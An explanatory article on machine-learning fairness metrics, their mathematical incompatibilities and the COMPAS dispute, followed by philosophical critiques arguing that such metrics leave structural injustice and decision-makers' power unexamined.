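# Fairness metrics in machine learning and the critique that they leave structural power in place

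## What fairness metrics measure

A fairness metric is a number that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups of people. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a medical test or release before trial. Researchers use fairness metrics to check whether such a system treats a protected group worse than others. A protected group is one defined by a trait, such as race or sex, on which law or custom forbids discrimination. Such metrics predate machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several for educational and employment tests and showed that they could not all hold at once.

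Fairness metrics returned to public attention in 2016, with a dispute over a risk score used in American courts. Since then, a growing number of critics have argued that these metrics correct how outcomes are distributed but do not address causes of inequality such as colonial history, institutions and control over the systems themselves. Judging that argument requires knowing what the metrics compute.

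### From past records to a decision

The developer of a lending system starts with records of past borrowers. Each record holds what the lender knew at the time, such as income and credit history, and whether the borrower repaid. Repayment is the target variable, the quantity the model learns to predict. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that connect the lender's information to repayment and produces a score, which estimates the chance that a new applicant with given characteristics will repay. The lender then chooses a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it.

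The threshold depends on how much money each outcome gains or loses. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives a credit example in which a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. At that ratio, a loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is six in seven, or about 86%.

Deleting race or sex from the records does not make the score neutral, because many other features correlate slightly with group membership and together can reveal it. In the chapter's example, a visit to one website is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a long list of visits allows an accurate guess.

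A hypothetical lender scores 1,000 applicants in each of two groups and sorts them into a high band and a low band. In both groups, 90% of the high band and 40% of the low band repay. Group A has 800 people in the high band and group B has 400. The lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 86%, so it approves the high band and refuses the low band, without considering anyone's group.

| | Group A | Group B |
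|---|---|---|
| Approved (high band) | 800 | 400 |
| Approved, repay | 720 | 360 |
| Approved, default | 80 | 40 |
| Refused (low band) | 200 | 600 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 80 | 240 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 120 | 360 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question. Here 800 people in group A and 600 in group B would repay, so the base rates are 80% and 60%.

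### Four criteria

Write D = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for repayment, S for the score and G for the group.

Demographic parity is the requirement that each group receive favourable decisions at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender fails demographic parity, with approval rates of 80% and 40%. The criterion is appealing partly because an auditor can check it without knowing who repaid. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections. First, a lender could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass, as long as the approval rates matched. *Classification* adds that the carelessly chosen group would then default more often and acquire a bad record. Second, when repayment rates differ between groups, even a lender that could foresee every repayment would fail, because it would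 approve 800 people in group A and 600 in group B.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, the requirement that true-positive and false-positive rates be the same in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

The true-positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the lender approves. It is 720 out of 800 in group A, or 90%, and 360 out of 600 in group B, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of people who would default that the lender approves. It is 80 out of 200 in group A, or 40%, and 40 out of 400 in group B, or 10%. So the lender refuses 40% of the people in group B who would repay, compared with 10% in group A, and a person who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. A weaker version, equal opportunity, compares only the true-positive rates.

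Supporters of equalized odds value it because it shows whether a system's mistakes harm some groups more than others. Critics object that it treats the target variable, the recorded outcome, as the measure of what each person deserved. If past injustice shaped those records, it also distorts the test.

Calibration is the requirement that a given score mean the same chance of the outcome in each group:

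P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

The lender's score is calibrated, because the high band means 90% and the low band 40% whichever group the applicant comes from. A loan officer who trusts the score then has no reason to read it differently for different groups. But ordinary training tends to produce calibration anyway. The textbook fits a standard model to US census data to predict income, without any fairness constraint, and finds it close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Requiring calibration may therefore change very little.

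Predictive parity is the requirement that the people selected succeed at the same rate in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The lender also satisfies predictive parity, since 90% of approved borrowers repay in both groups. With only two bands, a calibrated score gives predictive parity automatically. With more, it usually does not, as Benger and Ligett (2026) explain in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*. Suppose the high band were split into two, one repaying at 96% and the other at 88%. Group A has 600 people in the first and 200 in the second, while group B has 100 and 300. Each band still has the same repayment rate in both groups. Yet approved borrowers from group A would now repay at 94% and those from group B at 90%, because most of group A's are in the 96% band and most of group B's are in the 88% band.

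### Why the criteria conflict

The lender passes two tests and fails two. It could try to repair the failures, and the arithmetic shows what happens.

To reach demographic parity at an 80% approval rate, the lender would have to approve 400 people from group B's low band. Of these, 160 would repay and 240 would default. The repayment rate among group B's approved borrowers would fall from 90% to 65%, so predictive parity would no longer hold, and the false-positive rate in group B would rise from 10% to 70%.

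Equalized odds is harder to reach because the lender has no single cutoff that produces it. Hardt and colleagues showed how to reach it with a different rule for each group and some randomness. For this lender, the best error rates that both groups can share are a true-positive rate of about 69% and a false-positive rate of about 31%. The lender would approve 615 of group A's 800 high-band applicants, chosen by lottery. In group B, it would approve the whole high band plus 138 low-band applicants, also chosen by lottery. The groups would then differ in their repayment rates instead of their error rates, with 90% of approved borrowers repaying in group A and 77% in group B.

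Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, found the same kind of harm in real medical data. They estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American adults and assumed that screening does more good than harm for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. By that standard, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients should be screened. To screen 85% of every group, a clinic would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some White patients would then get a test likely to do them more harm than good, and some Asian patients would miss one they needed. This is a strong argument against moving thresholds to equalize a metric across groups, but a weaker one against measuring the gap. Measuring it can push decision-makers to collect better information about the group whose outcomes they predict badly, which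 was part of the reason Hardt and colleagues gave for their criterion.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the conflict into one equation. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the success rate among those selected, and TPR and FPR the true-positive and false-positive rates. Then, for any group and any yes-or-no rule that selects someone who succeeds,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

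This gives 4 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 40%, for group A and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.6, or 10%, for group B. Predictive parity fixes the middle term at the same value in both groups. If the base rates differ, the first term differs, so the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups. Predictive parity and equalized odds are therefore incompatible, except in two cases. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) identifies these as when the groups have equal base rates and when the rule makes no false positives. A lender whose approved borrowers all repaid would fall under the second exception, even if it rejected many other people who would have repaid.

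Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They asked for calibration in each group, in the strict sense that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of the outcome. They also asked for two balance conditions, which require the average score to be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. The lender's score fails both balance conditions. Future repayers average 0.85 in group A and 0.70 in group B, and future defaulters average 0.60 in group A and 0.45 in group B.

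The proof is short enough to run on the lender's numbers. In a calibrated system the scores in a group must add up to the number of people who repay. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y that of repayers, and suppose both averages are the same in the two groups:

Group A: 200x + 800y = 800

Group B: 400x + 600y = 600

The first line gives x = 4(1 − y) and the second gives x = 1.5(1 − y). Both can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means that every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. This is perfect prediction, one of the theorem's two exceptions. The other is equal base rates, which would make the two lines the same equation. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can roughly meet all three conditions only if prediction is roughly perfect or base rates are roughly equal. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a human loan officer faces the same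 limit.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, showed that demographic parity is compatible with equalized odds only if base rates are equal or the classifier is random. In their example of the random case, an invented bank shortlists 30% of mortgage applicants in each of two groups, and within each group it shortlists 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. The shortlist meets both criteria but does not help the bank identify who would repay.

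Matsui Smola and Smola have since gone further, proving that when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three underlying ideas: equal scores overall, equal scores among people with the same outcome, and equal meaning for a given score. They also proved that a system that passes any finite list of criteria can still fail another, even with equal base rates, as long as the two groups' data differ in some way. The second theorem relies on a very demanding standard, under which every difference between the groups' data counts as a possible unfairness. Still, it gives regulators a reason not to certify a system as fair with a fixed checklist.

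### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that the company Northpointe sold to American courts to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with arrest records for the following two years. "Positive" here means a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas in lending it gives the applicant a loan.

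In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica compared COMPAS risk ratings with later arrests for 7,214 people. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

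Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion, objecting that ProPublica had ignored the two groups' different base rates. It said that the score was equally accurate for both groups and satisfied predictive parity. ProPublica's own tables largely support the claim of predictive parity. Of the defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest. Chouldechova then showed that both sides could be right, because a score that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates when base rates differ as much as they did in this data (51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants). She also found the imbalance in error rates across the whole range of cutoffs, so it did not depend on ProPublica's choice of cutoff.

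Later work has questioned the data more than the theorem. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how ProPublica built its dataset. The error raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely changed the false-positive and false-negative rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, used causal inference and found that the dataset itself was racially biased and that models such as COMPAS made the bias worse. The impossibility results take base rates as given, but the base rate here was a rate of recorded arrests, which depends on the police as well as on the defendants.

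### The structural critique in short

An analyst can compute every metric above without learning why 800 people in one group and 400 in the other reached the high band, or who set the terms of the loan. This is the strongest short version of the structural critique. It combines three claims, and a reader can accept one without the others.

One claim is that metrics miss causes. Group B might consist of young workers with short credit histories, as in the mortgage example of Bargh and colleagues. Or it might consist of people whose parents could not get a mortgage because of their race, which philosophers call structural injustice. The table of lending results could be identical in both cases, and every metric would then be identical too. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that a test using only outcomes, predictions and group membership cannot always distinguish situations that arose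 in different ways and that people would judge differently. *Classification* concedes the same limit. People who helped develop the metrics accept the claim, so the remaining disagreement is over how much it matters.

The critics also hold that metrics accept the decision-maker's goals. In the textbook's credit example, the lender's objective is to maximise profit under every criterion, and demographic parity or equalized odds only limits how it may do so. The textbook acknowledges that its simple costs leave out details such as the terms of the loan. Those terms affect the repayment figures of 90% and 40%, which describe one particular loan. At a lower interest rate, some of the people now in the low band might well have repaid.

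The remaining claim is that metrics displace reform. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that metrics confine attention to isolated decisions, so reformers try to make those decisions fair and leave the surrounding inequality in place. An algorithm that passes can then lend legitimacy to an unjust institution. Because this claim is about how people behave, no theorem can settle it. COMPAS, a scoring system used in court, offers some evidence on each side. A comparison of error rates brought it to national attention. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, whose author helped prove the Kleinberg theorem, recommends using metrics for this kind of diagnosis. But the same article recounts that the debate that followed was largely about how to measure racial bias in risk scores.

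## Why equal treatment by an algorithm can leave injustice in place

The claim that fairness metrics miss the causes of inequality draws on an older dispute about what justice covers. Many philosophers have treated social justice as distributive justice, the right allocation of benefits and burdens among people. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that this view leaves out much of what makes a society unjust. Critics of fairness metrics have applied her argument to algorithms.

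### Young's objection to the distributive view

Young thought distribution mattered, and she gave priority to getting basic goods to people in severe need. But she objected to treating every question of justice as if people were dividing a stock of goods and comparing their portions.

One of Young's examples is an Ohio city where a major employer announced that it would close its plant, putting half the city out of work without warning. Residents complained that no private company should have the right to make such a decision alone, and offers of compensation did not address that complaint. Another example is clerical workers who typed numbers into a terminal all day at a monitored speed. Young thought they would have the same grievance even if they earned $30,000 a year, because it was about how employers divided up the work.

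She found two faults in the distributive view. First, it directs attention to who has what and away from the institutions that produce the pattern. People can hold more or less land or shares, but not more or less of the law that determines what an owner may do with them. Second, when theorists extend the view to power, opportunity or self-respect, they treat these as possessions, although they exist only in the relations between people.

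Young proposed starting from oppression and domination instead. Oppression keeps people from developing and using their abilities, and domination keeps them from taking part in decisions that govern their lives. *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024) applies both concepts to data-driven systems. Naudts mentions delivery drivers managed by an automated system that they have no insight into or control over. Even if a company equalized the jobs that the system assigns to men and women, the drivers would have no more say in how they are managed.

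### Injustice without a wrongdoer

Young developed the idea of structural injustice further in *Responsibility for Justice*, published after she died in 2006. Its main example is Sandy, a single mother of two who is close to homelessness. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) recounts that the landlords and agents she dealt with obeyed the law and treated her decently. Her trouble came from the normal workings of the housing market and from changes in how owners used and developed property. Young still judged her position unjust, because no one in a rich society should be so insecure while others benefit from the practices that cause that insecurity.

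*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) quotes the definition behind this judgment. Structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their capacities, while the same processes give other people power or wide opportunities. It arises as many people and institutions pursue their own goals, mostly "within the limits of accepted rules and norms". Poverty alone does not meet this definition, because the process that harms one group must also advantage another.

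If no one did wrong, looking for a culprit will not help Sandy. In the usual model of responsibility, a court or the public finds out who caused a harm and holds them to account. Young therefore added a second, the social connection model, in which everyone whose actions feed into an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, the privileges they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act collectively through bodies such as unions or churches. Tenants like Sandy bear some responsibility too, though for people in a weak position it may amount to little more than organizing to put pressure on more powerful people.

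### Mandy's loan

Kasirzadeh adapts Sandy's story to algorithms. Mandy is a low-paid worker with two children in a fast-growing city. A large technology company, the Tech Giant, has helped drive up housing costs, and its well-paid employees are buying all the property they can find. Mandy's landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. She cannot afford another home, so she applies for a bank loan. Because of the Tech Giant's involvement, an algorithm now allocates these loans.

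Under public pressure, the company makes the algorithm satisfy an equality-of-opportunity metric. Mandy receives the maximum loan, and the company announces in a press release that it has put social justice into practice. Rents do not change, and Kasirzadeh expects Mandy to pile up debt and end up worse off than before.

The argument drawn from the example has five steps:

1. Most fairness metrics are about distribution, because they compare how decisions or errors fall across groups.
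2. An algorithm operates as part of the institutions around it, so what a loan does for Mandy depends on rents, wages and the company's power.
3. Some injustices arise from those surroundings, and reallocating loans does not remove them.
4. A system can therefore satisfy a metric while the injustice continues.
5. A fair allocation has little moral significance as long as the source of the injustice remains.

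The hypothetical lender from the previous section shows why the fourth step is hard to deny. At first, 600 people in group B would repay a loan. Suppose that rents then rise and only 300 still could. A lender that approves 90% of would-be repayers in both groups satisfies equal opportunity before and after the rise, even though the number of such people it approves in group B falls from 540 to 270. The comparison no longer includes the 300 people whom the rent increase moved into the "would default" column.

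Kasirzadeh needs the fifth step to conclude that the fairness of the loan algorithm is "largely beside the point". Without it, Kasirzadeh would have shown only that a metric does not measure everything, which the people who developed the metrics already accept.

The example supports that step partly through details that other cases might lack. Mandy's loan is likely to hurt her. If it had paid for training that raised her wages enough to cover the new rent, the decision would have mattered a great deal to her, even in an unchanged city. The company behind the algorithm is also driving up rents, which makes the metric look like a cover. The same metric at an unconnected credit union would not arouse that suspicion. Kasirzadeh grants that some metrics can be justified locally and describes distributive and structural justice as complements. The example therefore gives good reason not to treat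 passing a fairness metric as evidence that the surrounding institutions are just, but less reason to think that the metric hardly matters.

The Tech Giant also fits Young's theory awkwardly. Kasirzadeh names the company's effect on living conditions as the key cause of the injustice, although landlords, the mayor and the city council contribute. Young distinguished structural injustice from harms traceable to a particular agent or policy. If one company is mainly responsible, the city could tax it or make it pay for housing without a new model of responsibility.

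Sandy's situation is harder for a lender to address because no one at the bank can lower rents. Drawing on Young's four considerations, Kasirzadeh argues that the few people who choose a metric should ask whether their choice adds to structural injustice, that companies with more influence should do more, and that engineers have duties as citizens beyond their code. But these considerations do not specify how much action is enough, and Kasirzadeh leaves the trade-off between structural and distributive demands to later research.

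### Measuring distance from an ideal

In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) reach a similar criticism through a philosophical debate about method. In ideal theory, philosophers describe a perfectly just society and judge the real one by how far it falls short. In non-ideal theory, they start from a particular injustice, look for its causes and ask who should change them. Fazelpour and Lipton regard most work on fairness metrics as small-scale ideal theory, because researchers decide what would be equal in a fair world, measure the gap and adjust the algorithm to shrink it.

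Similar gaps can have very different causes. In American higher education, demographic parity fails both between white and East Asian students and between white and Black students. East Asian students are well represented despite a history of discrimination against them, while the low representation of Black students results from such a history. Someone who tried to restore parity in both cases would treat them as the same problem.

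Closing a gap in selection rates can also help the wrong people. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an earlier experiment with data from graduate admissions in computer science. The researchers did not let the algorithm consider gender directly, but trained it to select men and women at equal rates. It did this by favouring applicants who resembled the typical woman in the data. This helped applicants in subfields that had attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction, at the expense of those in male-dominated subfields such as machine learning. The women in the male-dominated subfields were also disadvantaged, although they were the applicants most needed for diversity.

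This result depends on combining a parity target with a ban on using gender. An algorithm that could use gender might have favoured women in every subfield. The experiment therefore shows that a parity target can, but does not necessarily, misdirect efforts to repair injustice.

A gap between groups also does not show who should close it or by how much, as when schools disadvantage a group and employers then hire fewer of its members. The difference in hiring rates does not establish how much of it the employer should correct. Fazelpour and Lipton interpret the impossibility theorems similarly. A decision-maker controls only its own predictions and cannot remove every inherited disparity by changing them. On their reading, the theorems indicate that the world is not ideal but do not prove that fairness is impossible.

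That point corrects a common misunderstanding, but it is overstated if it implies that unequal base rates always come from injustice. Older people have more heart disease than younger people, for example, and the theorems also apply to a model that predicts heart disease. The alternative that Fazelpour and Lipton recommend is also difficult, because it requires a causal account of how a disparity arose and of what an intervention would do over time, and people will disagree about the value judgments in both. Fazelpour and Lipton still consider many metrics useful for finding disparities that deserve investigation.

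### Status and power in a hiring market

Some injustices involve no gap between groups. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering the facts of the case. These decisions satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds, but the judge still wrongs people who were entitled to a proper hearing.

*It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (Fish and Stark, 2022) presents a formal model of equal but bad treatment. It draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in 1999 that the point of equality is to end oppression and create a community in which people relate to one another as equals. Philosophers call this relational equality. A society could divide its goods evenly and still lack relational equality if some people could order others about or treat them as inferior.

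In the model, a firm offers a candidate a wage w between 0 and 3. If the candidate accepts, the payoffs are:

Candidate: w − 1

Firm: 2 − w

The candidate breaks even at a wage of 1, and a wage of 1.5 gives each side 0.5. If the candidate refuses, both get whatever the wider market provides.

Suppose both sides believe the candidate could earn only 0.5 elsewhere, and the firm expects to do no better by hiring someone else. The firm offers 0.5 and the candidate accepts, ending with −0.5 while the firm gets 1.5. The market might have paid 1.5, but neither side finds out because the candidate never looks elsewhere. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Given their beliefs, neither side has a reason to act differently, and nothing happens that would prove the beliefs wrong. The belief becomes true if every firm in the market comes to share it.

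Fish and Stark call an equilibrium blatantly unfair if one side gains nothing or loses, although another equilibrium would give both sides a positive payoff. If the firm offers 0.5 to every candidate, and all are equally productive, the offers satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. But every candidate who accepts such an offer loses, even though the firm has no prejudice against any group and does not use group membership to guess at productivity.

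In the model, a candidate who knows that the market pays 1.5 will refuse the same offer of 0.5 and gain 0.5 elsewhere. The firm's rule for making offers is identical in the two cases, so no test of the rule alone can distinguish the exploited candidate from the one who refuses. The difference lies in what the candidates believe and what other options they have.

The model is weaker as evidence for relational equality in particular. Its definition of unfairness depends entirely on payoffs, and Fish and Stark acknowledge that a minimum standard of welfare would also rule out the bad outcome. Such a standard is distributive. A firm that paid 1.5 and bullied its staff would not count as unfair under the definition, even though relational egalitarians object to exactly that kind of treatment. The model also has a case that favours group metrics. If a single employer has a fixed number of jobs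 and the candidates have no alternatives, offering a job to one person denies it to another, and no way of filling the jobs counts as blatantly unfair. Fish and Stark call this the natural setting for group fairness, but suggest that it may give policymakers a reason to change the market.

### How well the replies work

Defenders of distributive justice can reply to Young that societies distribute power and opportunity as well as goods. The Ohio residents wanted a say over the plant, and a theorist can treat that as a right to decide and ask who should hold it. Young anticipated this and replied that power is a relation rather than a thing. She was right, but a record of who may decide what still describes much of that relation.

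A more specific defence concerns John Rawls, the most influential modern theorist of distributive justice. Rawls took the subject of justice to be the "basic structure" of society, the institutions that determine how people come to have rights, opportunities and income. Young shared this intuition but thought Rawls was wrong to set some institutions apart, because considerations of justice apply to all social interaction. A review of her *Responsibility for Justice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether any of her concerns fall outside his theory. Rawls's principles require fair equality of opportunity and whichever available arrangement leaves the worst-off group best off. One could in principle use both to judge a housing market, although the reviewer admits that they would not guarantee everyone a home.

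These replies weaken Young's case against distributive theories more than they weaken the case against metrics. Equal opportunity does not measure rents, decision rights or the position of the worst-off. To judge whether Mandy's city is just, a follower of Rawls would have to study its housing policy, and would agree with Kasirzadeh that the loan metric is not enough. The metrics' main limitation is their narrow scope, whether or not one calls them distributive. As Naudts points out, they cover only one moment and only the people who were in a position to apply.

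In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), Hertweck, Heitz and Loi interpret fairness metrics more modestly. A theory of justice describes what each individual should receive, and no real system delivers that exactly. In their view, a group metric tests whether the departures from the theory fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

They illustrate this with a set of students who all deserve a B. A biased teacher gives a C to everyone in one small group. Because there are few Cs, the grades as a whole look nearly right, and only a comparison between the groups reveals the bias. In a second example, a bank clerk decides on loans by tossing a coin. Many applicants get the wrong decision, but no group fares worse than another. An evaluator therefore needs two tests, one for how far each person's result is from what they deserve and another for how the errors are distributed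 across groups.

This scheme handles Fish and Stark's hiring market well. If justice requires that every worker at least break even, the wage of 0.5 fails the first test before anyone compares groups. The scheme does not answer Kasirzadeh's critique, and Hertweck and colleagues do not claim that it does. They use "structural injustice" to mean a biased pattern of errors in a system's data, and they distinguish this from Young's meaning. They agree with Kasirzadeh that metrics leave out power and social dynamics, and they urge practitioners not to treat a satisfied criterion as proof of justice. Fazelpour and Lipton's objection also still applies, because we can know how far a result departs from an ideal without knowing why.

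A lender might reply that no one should expect a loan algorithm to fix a housing market. Young's own model partly supports this, because it ties responsibility to power, and a lender has far more power over its approvals than over rents. If the lender turns down a creditworthy applicant because of a biased score, the applicant has a legitimate complaint, and correcting the score would resolve it without waiting for housing reform.

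The reply works only for lenders that claim no more than this. Fazelpour and Lipton cite a hiring company, Pymetrics, that claimed more, describing its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on demographic parity alone. The reply also fails when the decision itself does harm. Mandy's lender could have compared her income with local rents to judge whether the loan would leave her better off. Equal opportunity does not require this check, because the metric counts every approval of someone who would repay as a success.

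## How fairness metrics take over the decision-maker's goals

Every loan to someone who will repay counts as a success both under equal opportunity and for the lender. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, built a formal argument on this overlap. They contend that most fairness metrics take the decision-maker's goal as given and define unfairness only as unequal treatment of people who would serve that goal equally well.

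### Merit as the decision-maker defines it

In their model, a firm, court or school tries to maximise

E[W(M − c)]

W is the decision, which equals 1 if the person gets the job, loan or place and 0 if not. M is the person's "merit", meaning whatever the decision-maker wants more of, such as productivity. The cost of a favourable decision is c, which for an employer is the wage. E is the average over all applicants. An employer gains M − c from each person it hires and nothing from the rest, so the expression is its average profit per applicant.

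The decision-maker cannot see M in advance, so it does best by choosing everyone whose predicted M is above c.

The hypothetical two-group lender fits this model. M is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would default. Because a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, c is 6/7, which gives the 86% cutoff. If a repaid loan earns one unit, the lender makes a profit of 360 units from its 1,080 repaid loans and 120 defaults.

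"Merit" here need not be admirable. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) imagines a company that promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to add most to profit. The company passes over two Black employees because the algorithm predicts that one is likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives. An economist who judges these decisions by profit would find no discrimination.

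### Perfect prediction

Suppose the lender could foresee every repayment. To maximise profit, it would approve everyone with M = 1 and refuse everyone with M = 0. Average merit among approved borrowers would then be 1 in both groups:

E[M | W = 1, G = A] = E[M | W = 1, G = B] = 1

This is predictive parity, and it follows from the definitions alone, regardless of the groups' histories. Kasy and Abebe derive a parallel result for true-positive rates.

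The lender would approve all 1,400 future repayers, and its profit would rise to 1,400 units. Its true-positive rate would be 100% and its false-positive rate zero in both groups. Its scores, all 1 or 0, would be calibrated. It would therefore meet every criterion that takes repayment into account while approving 80% of one group and 60% of the other. It would fail only demographic parity, which ignores repayment and which Kasy's review treats as an exception to the argument.

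In Kasy and Abebe's model, a decision-maker violates predictive parity only if it sacrifices its own objective, measures the outcome wrongly or predicts imperfectly. They conclude that predictive parity gives little basis for criticizing a firm that does none of these things.

No real lender predicts perfectly, so Kasy later proved a version for lenders that come close. The less profit a lender loses through wrong decisions, the tighter the limit on the gaps in its error rates and repayment rates. This lender currently earns 26% of the perfect-foresight profit, and under Kasy's formula it would need about 98% to guarantee a gap in true-positive rates below ten percentage points.

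At that distance, a metric can conflict sharply with the lender's goal. The lender already makes as much profit as its information allows, but its decisions fail equalized odds. To satisfy the metric, it could approve about 69% of repayers and 31% of defaulters in each group, but this would turn its profit of 360 units into a loss of about 138. No other pair of rates shared by both groups would earn a profit either. Across both groups, 1,400 repayers bring in one unit each and 600 defaulters cost six each, so to break even, the lender's approval rate for repayers must be at least 2.6 times its rate for defaulters. In group A, the highest ratio it can achieve is 2.25. Unless it could change the loan's terms or improve its predictions, a lender bound by equalized odds would do best to stop lending.

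Most of these metrics take their definition of merit from the decision-maker, but satisfying them can still cost the decision-maker a great deal of money. Kasy's strongest claim, that fairness in this sense encodes the interests of owners, is therefore too broad.

### Three limits

Kasy and Abebe identify three limits of these metrics, and give an invented example of each in which unfairness falls while inequality rises.

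The first limit is that metrics legitimise inequality that merit appears to justify. In the example, an employer that knows only each applicant's group hires everyone, because average productivity in both groups exceeds the wage. Once it can see individual productivity, it hires only the productive applicants. Predictive parity now holds, even though the other applicants are left without jobs.

Better prediction doesn't always have this effect. If the two-group lender replaced its current scores with perfect predictions, it would approve 1,400 people instead of 1,200, and the gap in approval rates would shrink from 40 percentage points to 20. The result is different in the employer's example because everyone there started with a job.

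The second limit is that metrics compare treatment within the algorithm and leave out the inequality that existed beforehand. Kasy and Abebe imagine two groups of equal size, each half productive and half unproductive. Members of the advantaged group start with 1 unit of welfare and members of the disadvantaged group with 0, and a job adds 1. The employer can see who is productive. At first it receives a subsidy for hiring from the disadvantaged group, so it hires everyone in that group. Then the government abolishes the subsidy.

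| Applicant | Welfare with subsidy | Welfare without subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 | 0 |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Advantaged, productive | 2 | 2 |

With the subsidy, half of the disadvantaged workers the employer hires are productive, compared with all of the advantaged ones, so predictive parity fails. Without it, everyone hired is productive and predictive parity holds. But removing the subsidy also raises the variance of welfare from 3/16 to 1/2 and doubles the gap between the groups' average welfare from 0.5 to 1.

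This example is a stronger objection to fairness metrics than the perfect-prediction result, because it also applies to demographic parity. After the abolition, the employer hires half of each group and makes no errors, so it satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. However, the calculation leaves out who pays for the subsidy, which a full comparison of welfare would have to include.

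The third limit is that metrics don't account for inequality within groups. In the last example, the government orders an employer to equalize average productivity among the people it hires from each group. The employer complies by rejecting the less productive half of one group, although each would have been profitable to hire. Nobody in the other group gains, and the variance of outcomes rises from about 1.2 to 1.6.

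### An algorithm's effect on inequality

Kasy and Abebe propose two alternatives to metrics. One is to estimate what an algorithm does to inequality. Let Y be the outcome that matters to the person, such as income, with Y¹ its value if W = 1 and Y⁰ its value if W = 0. Then

Y = W × Y¹ + (1 − W) × Y⁰

An auditor chooses an outcome, a measure of inequality and a population, which could be a whole country instead of only the applicants. The auditor then estimates how changing the decision for each kind of person would affect the measure, and adds up these effects to compare algorithms.

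The estimate requires comparing people who have the same recorded features but received different decisions for reasons unrelated to their outcomes. An algorithm makes this easier in one way, because an auditor can know every feature it used. But a strict cutoff makes the comparison impossible, as Kasy acknowledges in his review. A lender that approves everyone in the high band leaves no refused high-band applicants to study.

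Kasy and Abebe tried the method on the COMPAS data, where W = 1 means a risk score above 4, M is a new arrest within two years and Y is time in jail. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical sets. In one, they lowered Black defendants' scores and raised white defendants' scores by one point. In the other, they gave a 10 to everyone who was later arrested and a 1 to everyone else.

| | Race-adjusted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
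|---|---|---|---|
| New arrests among those scored above 4 (Black / white) | 67% / 55% | 64% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
| Average days in jail (Black / white) | 49.1 / 36.9 | 53.0 / 29.5 | 65.9 / 42.9 |
| Racial gap in days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Spread of the middle half of defendants, in days | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

Predictive parity improves from left to right, yet the racial gap in jail time nearly doubles between the adjusted and the actual scores. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between racial groups grows at each step, but by their own figures it falls slightly at the last one, while the spread among defendants as a whole grows.

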